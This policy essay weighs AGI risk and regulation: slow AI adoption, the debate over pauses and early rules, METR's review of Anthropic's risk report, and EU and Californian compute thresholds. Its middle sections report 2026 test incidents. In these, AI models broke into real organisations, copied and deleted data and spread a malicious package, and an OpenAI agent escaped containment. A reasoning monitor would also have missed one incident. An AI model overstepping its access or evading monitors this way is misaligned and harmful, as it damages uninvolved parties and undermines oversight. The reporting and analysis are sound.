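In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. They argue that if someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would switch it off and its maker would redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of anything important.

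### Many users, small measured gains

More than a billion people use AI, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but these figures don't show how much people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that an hour of work with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of their working hours to raise productivity by 10%.

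Studies of AI's effect on work have had mixed results. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which management consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but did substantially worse on tasks outside them. They also cite a 2025 study of Denmark by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which found that AI had barely affected the wider economy by early 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, so both results may understate the present gains.

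Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, according to the same review. This spending suggests that they expect much larger gains from AI, but it doesn't measure what users have gained so far, and a company may also spend heavily just to keep up with rivals.

This evidence mostly supports slow diffusion. It does not show that the gains will stay small, since electricity also took decades to pay off.

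These figures are also a poor guide to safety, because they would look much the same whether or not a laboratory had built something dangerous. AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own models, so AI is spreading fastest where outsiders can observe it least. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can base policies for workers on changes in the job market, but should base safety measures on what the models can do.

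### Break-ins during testing

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment in the incident that ended with the attack on Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Meta and Google later confirmed similar incidents (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

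Anthropic found a fourth incident in August and published a detailed assessment in September. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target's computer and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
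| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
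| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | Decided that the internet was a replica, then stopped when it realised it was real |

The damage was small compared with the catastrophes people fear from AI, but it happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release. The incidents partly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's theory, because the models failed before anyone had given them important work. But the failures harmed companies that were not involved in the tests.

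The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (2026) reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* that two of the companies did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them. Anthropic itself did not discover the January incident involving Opus 4.6 until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 test records but missed the relevant ones. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. A legal duty to report incidents would not have revealed the January case any sooner, because Anthropic did not know about it.

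### OpenAI's pauses

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI wrote that it had become more concerned because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

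OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches this level, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI therefore assumes that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous before the public can use it.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent that was supposed to look up information found a gap in the restrictions on its training environment and reached a public chatbot on the internet. According to 北京商报, an automatic monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the alarm reached human reviewers three minutes later, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI abandoned the training run involved and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, while ChatGPT continued as normal.

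OpenAI considered this less serious than the earlier incident, and reaching a chatbot is a minor harm. But this agent, unlike the Claude models, had not been told to hack anything, and its training already penalised such escapes.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The precautions are sensible, but they show how much OpenAI still had to fix after months of warnings.

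### Why the incidents may be ordinary security failures

Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. One outside partner had built all four tests. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos reaches a similar conclusion about both Anthropic and OpenAI. McKerchar says the OpenAI case is more about containment than about an attacker, and thinks long-established security practices still decide how such cases end.

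The Claude models were also doing roughly what the testers had asked, and they lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its products. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* stresses that neither company's models would have hacked anyone without prompting. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they did, work with other agents or pursue a goal of their own. It calculated that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells, would have blocked the three main incidents.

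If this explanation is right, governments can rely on fairly familiar rules. They could, for example, require companies to prove that a test environment is isolated before using it, and to pay for any damage. Such rules would be useful even if AGI were decades away.

Anthropic's first search found break-ins in only six of roughly 141,000 test runs. This low rate is weak evidence of how models behave when they have the chance to break in, because a model with no open connection had no such chance.

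### Why they may be early signs of worse

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often referred to the real internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Its researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 incident from different points while changing the evidence the model received. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped.

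Anthropic calls the two underlying problems biased reasoning and recklessness. They varied between models. Opus 4.7, for instance, became much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that is harder to blame on poor isolation. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI, testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic accepts that poor security contributed to the incidents it reviewed, including this one, but also blames the same two problems in the models.

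Other defences also performed badly. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

This is good evidence that something besides isolation also failed, but much weaker evidence that more capable models will behave worse. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models acted only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true this time.

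A simple formula helps separate the two explanations:

expected break-ins = test runs × chance that a run has a way out × chance that the model uses it

Suppose a company runs a model 100,000 times, one run in 1,000 has a way out, and the model uses it 30% of the time. The company should expect 30 break-ins. If it made isolation ten times more reliable, it should expect three, even with no change in the model's behaviour.

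However, whether a model can get out of isolation can depend on the model itself. In Anthropic's four incidents, people had left the connection open by mistake, but in OpenAI's two, the models found a way out themselves. If more capable models find more gaps, companies will have to keep improving their isolation just to prevent break-ins from becoming more common. A more capable model could also do more damage in each break-in. Ordinary security rules would still help, but a fixed standard would become less effective as models improved.

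### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the risk that misalignment in its models could cause one. It rated that risk "low" as of 15 July, up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

According to the report, known kinds of misalignment are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through use inside the company. The report also covers Model 2, which Anthropic had not released (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Model 2 was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, so a regulator who examined only public products would have missed Anthropic's most capable model.

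In October, METR published its opinion of this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

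The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

The reason for the low rating matters because good safeguards might still work on a somewhat more capable model, while limited capability stops being a protection as soon as the capability improves. At the pace METR measured, time horizons more than doubled between July and December. The risk did not necessarily grow by the same amount, but the July rating is of little use for judging December's models. The rating could become outdated even if the number of people using AI stayed the same.

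### How to tell a security failure from a warning sign

Companies could give each new model the same copy of a flawed test environment and record how often it looks for a way out, finds one and uses it. If more capable models found more exits but used them less often, better training would be compensating for greater ability. If they also used the exits more often, the incidents of 2026 would look like early signs of worse ones. The copy would have to be realistic enough that the models did not treat it as a simulation.

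The record of real incidents will also help test the security explanation. It will look right if companies isolate their tests properly and another year passes without a break-in, despite much more capable models. The September incident is slight evidence against it, since it came a month after OpenAI announced stronger safeguards. A model that hid its actions, or caused harm unrelated to its task, would be much stronger evidence against it.

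Outsiders need access to judge any of this. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. METR also ran a pilot study of the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In a progress report that June, METR (2026) judged that periodically assessing a whole company looked more promising than assessing each model when it goes on sale. Periodic assessments could also cover models that a company uses but never sells.

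## Whether unsettled disagreement is a reason to regulate early

Longer trials, repeated audits and shared records could settle many of the disputes about AGI, but all of them take time, and some need more capable AI than anyone has built. Governments have to decide what to do in the meantime. One argument treats the disagreement itself as a reason to act:

1. Experts disagree about how AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.
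2. They may still disagree when it arrives.
3. One possible outcome is an irreversible catastrophe.
4. Governments should therefore act now, before the experts agree.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that acting early would help. "Act" could mean anything from hiring a few engineers to stopping AI development.

### Irving's case for a pause

Geoffrey Irving worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and now holds the same post at Resolution, a nonprofit that studies alignment. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. He uses this rough figure to stress that several basic debates about AI remain open. He wants a pause now because he expects these debates to stay open until it is too late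 to change course.

One of these debates has lasted for years without either side persuading the other. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Irving recalled arguing with Dario Amodei in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei thought that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well when developers scaled it up. Irving expected a "phase shift" once AI passed human level, and thought that data from weaker models could not show which way the shift would go.

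Irving has seen training on one task fail to carry over to another. At DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a model that had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The developers could see that failure and change the training, but Irving thinks nobody might be able to correct a serious enough alignment failure in a superintelligence.

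This is better support for Irving's claim that the disagreement will last than for a pause. Irving expects superintelligence in two or three years but accepts that it could take 10 to 20. He told Reed that governments could take three kinds of action. Any government could, on its own, build defences against biological and computer attacks. Governments could also impose a pause of a few months just before a company trained an especially dangerous model, or negotiate a treaty for a longer slowdown. Irving wants them to attempt all three. But these measures differ enormously in cost and in how many countries have to cooperate, so a government can't decide how far to go based on uncertainty about AI alone.

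### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes the same problem without reaching Irving's conclusion. Its 2026 edition calls it the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on weak evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, while one that waits for strong evidence may get it too late. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* attributes the dilemma to technology moving faster than evidence. The Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's page on the new edition.

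According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the report's 2026 edition, published in February, concluded that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. A government could reasonably take that as a reason to wait. But by December the finding, like Anthropic's July risk rating, described much weaker models than the ones companies were using.

Scientists also lack a good way of reaching agreement. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and agreeing on what it means. Researchers produce a great deal of evidence, with more than 25,000 submissions in 2025 to NeurIPS, the leading AI conference. The International AI Safety Report summarises the evidence, but Bommasani knew of no established process for forming a consensus. The United Nations has since set up a scientific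 panel on AI, which might help.

Even a good process might not settle the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AGI researchers may not yet share standards for what counts as evidence. That would explain why supporters and critics of present methods could both cite the 2026 mathematics results as support, and why more results of the same kind won't bring them much closer to agreement.

### RAND's argument about unequal costs

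Supporters of early action often say that preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues give the arguments for and against this in their RAND report. If AI transforms society in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and legislators may panic. If the change does not come until 2050, governments will have paid early for experts and testing centres that are useful anyway.

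However, early regulation can do great harm that is hard to see. Big companies can afford to comply with complicated rules more easily than start-ups can. Limits on AI might also weaken tools that defend against attacks. They might discourage people from attempting some inventions, and nobody can count those losses. Sarma and colleagues add that supporters of early action could use the threat of catastrophe to justify almost any spending on precaution.

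The usual comparison is also somewhat unfair, because it compares the worst result of doing nothing with the result of the mildest kind of action. A premature testing centre wastes some public money, but an unnecessary ten-year pause could delay medicines that would have saved many lives.

Sarma and colleagues respond by sorting policies according to how far they depend on timing:

| Policy | What it assumes about timing |
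|---|---|
| Technical experts in government, capacity to test AI, tracking of trends, international forums | Very little |
| Support for research, training and computing infrastructure | Very little, but it works best if it is continuous |
| Strict safety requirements in the near future | Powerful AI may arrive soon |
| Waiting to see how AI affects jobs before helping workers | Change will be gradual |

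A government that waits is therefore also betting that it will have enough time to act, at least where workers are concerned. It can decide how much help to give after it sees people losing their jobs, but it may need years to set up the retraining programmes and unemployment insurance that deliver it. For dangerous capabilities, Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines.

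The policies in the first row work better in some scenarios than in others. If some company heads are right that human-level AI will arrive by 2029, many of these preparations will not be ready. Sarma and colleagues concede this and advise governments to begin with whatever they can do quickly. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down a date and that people should plan together for a wide range of dates. One agency could prepare emergency measures for next year while another trains specialists for the 2030s.

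### When acting now beats waiting

A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a government is considering a single rule:

- p is the chance that AI takes a fast and dangerous route.
- q is the chance that, if it does, clear warning comes in time to adopt the rule.
- L is the loss on that route without the rule.
- f is the share of the loss that the rule prevents.
- c is the cost of the rule.

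If the government acts now, it pays for the rule whatever happens, and it still risks the part of the loss that the rule doesn't prevent:

expected cost of acting now = c + p(1 − f)L

If it waits, it pays for the rule only if AI takes the dangerous route and the warning comes. If the warning doesn't come, the government suffers the whole loss:

expected cost of waiting = pq[c + (1 − f)L] + p(1 − q)L

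Acting now is better if its expected cost is lower. After simplifying, this gives:

p(1 − q)fL > c(1 − pq)

The left side is the loss that the rule prevents only if the government adopts it early. The right side is the extra amount the government expects to spend on the rule by not waiting. The following values are illustrations, not estimates:

| Case | p | q | f | Acting now is better if L exceeds |
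|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 95 × c |
| Warning is more likely | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 455 × c |
| The rule is less effective | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 475 × c |
| The dangerous route is less likely | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 495 × c |
| The dangerous route is as likely as not | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 15 × c |

Raising the chance of warning from 50% to 90% makes a disaster without warning one-fifth as likely. This weakens the case for acting now about as much as if the dangerous route were one-fifth as likely or the rule one-fifth as effective. Public arguments about the probability of doom therefore cover only part of the question. LeCun expects plenty of warning, while the AI Futures Project fears a takeoff inside a few companies that outsiders barely notice, so they would disagree about early rules even if they agreed on the chance of danger.

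The cost of the rule matters just as much. With the starting values, a pause that cost $1 trillion would be worthwhile only if it guarded against a loss of more than $95 trillion, which is somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. A duty to report safety tests might cost $10 million, and it would be worthwhile for losses above $190 billion even if it prevented only a thousandth of the loss.

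Irving thinks a pause would do less economic harm than people expect. He told Reed that businesses have barely learned to use existing models, so the economy could keep growing for years even if companies trained no new ones. He admits that stronger models would do more, and probably more cheaply, but he would rather give up some of those gains to have more time to work on safety.

The calculation is greatly simplified. For example, it assumes that a late rule costs the same as an early one, although a government in a hurry might write a clumsy rule that did much more damage. If the late rule cost five times as much, the threshold in the first row would fall from 95 to 75. The change is modest because the government would need the late rule in only 5% of cases.

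### Extinction and the precautionary principle

If the possible loss is human extinction, some people would treat L as infinite. It is then better to adopt any rule with a finite cost than to wait, as long as p and f are above zero and q is below one. This reasoning is one form of the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when an action might cause serious harm and the evidence is uncertain.

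The precautionary principle has several versions. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) criticises the strictest one, which bans an activity until someone proves it safe. Every revolutionary technology creates some risk, so this version would stop the development of transformative AI for the foreseeable future, even if the ban did more harm than the AI. The European Union uses a milder version that weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of failing to regulate.

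Winter and Bullock accept that the argument from infinite loss is sound in theory but doubt that governments can use it to decide what to do about AI. Advanced AI might prevent a catastrophic nuclear war or pandemic, so a ban could also lead to an infinite loss. If both options could lead to an infinite loss, the calculation can't rank them. A government still has to judge which policy makes catastrophe less likely, which was the original difficulty.

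### Objections to using guessed probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities without a sound basis should not drive policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but no such records exist for superintelligence. Without them, estimates of the chance of a catastrophic outcome vary widely. Axios lists one AI safety researcher at 99.99%, Elon Musk at about 20% and Amodei at 10–25%. Geoffrey Hinton, who gives 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such figures is "really just making a wild guess".

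Expertise doesn't seem to help much in predicting dates either. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would reach human level, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier forecasts that had failed.

Irving's 50% is vulnerable to this objection because unresolved debates don't automatically produce even odds. With four independent debates, each equally likely to go either way, the chance of catastrophe is about 6% if all four must go badly and about 94% if one is enough. The result depends on how the debates combine to produce catastrophe, and researchers disagree about that too.

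The best reply is that a government can't avoid the problem by waiting. If it rejects a rule that imposes little burden and guards against a very large loss, it is acting as if p(1 − q)f were tiny, and it has no better basis for that belief than for a higher estimate. Governments also prepare for wars and terrorist attacks without agreeing on how likely they are.

This reply works much better for cheap measures than for expensive ones. A reporting duty that costs $10 million passes the test across almost the whole range of estimates Axios lists. A pause might pass if the estimate is 50% and fail if it is 2%, so a government that chose a pause would be relying heavily on one expert's guess over another's. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against a pause, the policy Irving most wants.

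### Rules that are hard to undo

Early rules also tend to last. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which the US government tried to anticipate problems with home taping. Personal computers made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet worked better.

Whether this defeats the case for acting now depends on whether the government can replace a bad early rule. Suppose that an early rule would prevent 20% of the loss, and that one written after a warning would prevent 40% because legislators would understand the problem better. There is a 50% chance that the warning comes in time:

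- If the government waits, it prevents 20% of the loss on average, since it gets the better rule half the time and nothing otherwise.
- If it acts now and can't change the rule later, it also prevents 20%.
- If it acts now and can replace the rule after a warning, it prevents 30% on average.

In this example, an early rule that legislators can easily change has an advantage over waiting, but a permanent one does not, however large the loss is. Expiry dates and scheduled reviews could therefore matter as much as the rule itself.

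But the effects of waiting can also be hard to undo, because companies build products around whatever the law allows and customers come to depend on those products. Winter and Bullock, like Bengio, think that governments that start preparing only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late to respond in proportion to it.

### Rules that move the danger elsewhere

A rule may also fail to prevent harm, or increase it. Winter and Bullock doubt that limits on AI in liberal democracies would reduce the long-term risk of catastrophe, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research.

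Suppose companies in the countries that adopt a rule account for 60% of the danger, and the rule halves their share. The rule would then prevent 30% of the expected loss. But if some of the work moved abroad and the danger from other countries rose by half, from 40% to 60% of the original total, the rule would prevent only 10%. If the danger abroad rose by three-quarters, the rule would prevent nothing. If it rose by more, the rule would increase the expected loss, so f would be negative and a larger possible loss would strengthen the case against the rule.

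Plan A tries to solve this by getting China to agree before the slowdown begins. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes another method, in which one company would stop training frontier models, invite others to join, and resume if none did. In the meantime, it would move its researchers to alignment and product work, so it would still benefit from the pause. This limits how far the company could fall behind. However, Irving acknowledges that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the pause was influencing its rivals, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

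He is more optimistic about how many people would have to agree. He told Reed that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could slow frontier development substantially. A group that small is easier to bring together, but one refusal could defeat the plan.

A rule could also reduce the danger from AI while increasing the danger from whoever enforces it. Winter and Bullock cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to them to be abusing emergency powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. A government might need those same powers quickly in a real emergency. Winter and Bullock therefore leave broader emergency powers out of their plan. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

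### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock work at LawAI, a research institute for AI law. They call their own strategy "radical optionality", and it aims to avoid both strict early rules and inaction. A government would hold back from heavy regulation for now but quickly build its ability to regulate later. The case rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
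- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to manage them.
- A technology with such large military and civilian uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- The institutions for that oversight take years to build, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

These assumptions are much weaker than Irving's 50%. Someone can accept them without knowing which route AI will take or believing that catastrophe is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor might reject the first assumption, since they expect the transformation to take decades, but they support several of the same measures because those measures also build resilience.

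The third assumption is a reply to people who would leave AI to the market. Winter and Bullock observe that even someone who thinks governments overregulated nuclear power would not let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. They therefore think that people who oppose all regulation of AI usually do so because they doubt AI will become that powerful.

Their proposals include confidential reports to the government, independent audits, whistleblower protections and better security against model theft. Existing transparency laws already cover some of this. The reports need not be a burden, since Winter and Bullock estimate that an earlier US proposal would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They emphasize hiring most, because AI companies pay far more than governments do. One solution is a "reserve corps" of private experts the government could call on in an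 emergency.

These measures raise q, the government's chance of seeing a warning, and f, the effectiveness of the rules it writes. With the starting values, a government that waits prevents 1% of L on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2). If preparation raised q to 70% and f to 30%, waiting would prevent 2.1%, slightly more than the 2% that an unprepared government would prevent by acting now, and the government would have to impose the rule in only 7% of cases. People who dislike strict early rules therefore have a good reason to support reporting duties, because better warning makes such rules less necessary.

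The strategy is "radical" because of how much its supporters would spend. They think that even if a measure had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, the remaining 5% would justify the cost many times over. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning could justify almost anything. Winter and Bullock treat lost innovation as a serious harm but give almost no weight to public spending. Governments also have few AI experts and limited political attention, so they still have to choose which measures to adopt first.

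Timing is a harder problem, because institutions that take years to build may not be ready if Irving is right that superintelligence is two or three years away. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation might then no longer be enough and that strict regulation might become necessary. But even a well-informed government could put off strict regulation for too long.

### Commitments with triggers

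Legislators can make part of the decision in advance through an if-then commitment, a rule that takes effect only after a specified event, such as a test showing that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. People who expect the event next year can support the commitment because the rule will be ready, as can people who think the event will never happen and so expect the rule to impose no burden.

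AI companies' own safety frameworks work similarly, and they show how hard it is to define a trigger. Outside experts already disagree with Anthropic about whether it has crossed one of its thresholds for automated research. A government would face the same dispute, and the company would supply most of the evidence while having a strong interest in the outcome.

The trigger also has to leave companies enough time to put safeguards in place. Suppose regulators consider a model dangerous once its time horizon reaches 100 hours, and companies need a year to prepare the required safeguards. At the rate METR measured, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so if the trigger were set at 100 hours, models would reach about 1,000 hours by the time the safeguards were ready. To have them ready at 100 hours, regulators would need to set the trigger at about 10 hours, which public models have already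 passed. If companies could switch on the safeguards within a month, the trigger could be set at about 80 hours.

Sarma and colleagues advise against trip wires that automatically set off a fixed response when AI reaches a milestone. They would use milestones to prompt a new assessment instead. AI has passed professional examinations and quickly saturated benchmarks that testers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People found it hard to specify the important thresholds in advance and disagreed about what each one meant when AI reached it.

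An assessment is more flexible, but it reopens the disagreement the commitment was meant to avoid. A compromise would be to make a modest response automatic. For example, crossing a threshold could require outside testing and a one-month delay while legislators decided whether to do anything stronger. A false alarm would then do relatively little harm, and companies could not avoid a response by prolonging the argument.

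### Paying for better evidence

Governments can also try to reduce the uncertainty directly. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, 2025) proposes a technical report on AGI for the European Council, the body of EU national leaders. The report would state its uncertainties openly and ideally be finished within six months.

Bommasani wants NeurIPS to learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors meet repeatedly to discuss disagreements instead of voting on them. If they still can't agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms with defined probabilities and can record dissenting views. A similar process for AI would help legislators see what experts dispute. But the IPCC has produced six full assessments in 37 years, and an AI body would have to work far faster.

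New evidence is most valuable when it could change a decision. Using the same starting values, suppose the possible loss is 200 times the cost of the rule. If the chance of warning is 50%, the government should act, because 200 is above the threshold of 95. If the chance is 90%, it should wait, because 200 is below the threshold of 455. A study of how much warning to expect would then be worth paying for. If the loss were 1,000 times the cost, the government should act in both cases, and waiting for the study would only cause delay.

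Forecasts often leave out the effects of policy. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how much later AGI would arrive under a given limit on compute. The answers would help governments estimate a policy's effect, which public debate mostly ignores.

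Some uncertainty will remain however much governments spend. Irving questions whether good behaviour carries over to superintelligence. This is hard to test on weaker systems, although Resolution plans to study it with mathematical models and small experiments. A government that waited for a direct test would have to let someone build a superintelligence first.

### A model of gradual adoption

Economists have studied the related problem of how quickly to adopt a productive technology that might turn out to be harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that can raise productivity in many sectors and whose risks society learns about over time. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster.

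An example shows why the pace of adoption can increase. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is harmful, and if it is, a 30% chance each year that the harm becomes apparent. After five years with no sign of harm, the chance that the technology is harmful has fallen to just under 2%, so more sectors can adopt it with much less risk.

The model's most surprising result is that faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Imagine a firm that must either adopt now or wait a year to learn whether the technology is safe. Adopting now gains it $1 million this year, but there is a 10% chance that the technology is harmful, in which case the firm can't easily abandon it and loses five times what the technology could earn next year. If productivity rises by half, the expected loss is $750,000, so the firm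 should adopt now. If productivity triples, the expected loss is $1.5 million, so the firm should wait. This example is much simpler than the published model, but the reason is similar. Faster progress increases the possible loss from adopting now without increasing this year's gain.

Unregulated firms will adopt AI too quickly if other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a rule applying equally to every sector helps but generally isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the best result might come from combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions in particular sectors. A government might, for instance, let advertisers use a new system several years before hospitals could.

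This supports some early regulation without relying on Irving's odds of extinction. But it assumes that trouble-free years are good evidence of safety, which they would not be for an AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do otherwise. The model is also about adoption, and slower adoption by hospitals and banks would not have prevented the break-ins during testing in 2026.

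## What laws and bills assume about the route to AGI

A law on AI has to define whom it applies to and when its duties begin. Legislators can tie those duties to the size of a training run, the release of a product, the finances of a company or a particular use of AI. Each trigger reflects a guess about the way dangerous AI will arise. A law that applies only once a company releases a model, for example, does not cover harm the model causes in the laboratory before release.

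### The arithmetic of a training run

Several laws use compute thresholds. Developers can estimate the compute for pretraining with a simple rule:

training compute = 6 × parameters × fragments of text

The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network. For each fragment of text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the network. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion fragments:

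6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 sets one of 10^26. Llama 3.1 used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one.

Suppose a company has 16,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. It would reach 10^25 operations in 18 days and 10^26 in about six months. At $2 per chip per hour, the shorter run would cost about $14 million and the longer one $139 million. Many more companies can afford the shorter run.

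### The laws in Europe and California

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, mainly regulated uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. After general-purpose chatbots became popular, the EU "scrambled to modify" the Act to cover the models behind them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The draft's assumption about how AI would develop was out of date before the Act passed.

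The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can argue that its model lacks the most advanced capabilities. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its number of users, and can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to fine providers from August 2026.

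SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer that does this and has annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

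Those summaries matter if AGI comes from automated research. The European Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so a company using a model only to speed up its own research could argue that the Act did not yet apply. California's law does cover activity inside the laboratory, but mostly to collect information.

Incident reporting under SB 53 may yield little information, because the law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The break-ins during testing in 2026 hurt nobody, so companies probably did not have to report them on that ground.

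### What compute thresholds miss

Compute thresholds fit the view that AGI will come from ever larger training runs. Developers know roughly how much compute a run will need before they start it, so a law can impose duties before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The thresholds work less well if new abilities come from something other than larger training runs.

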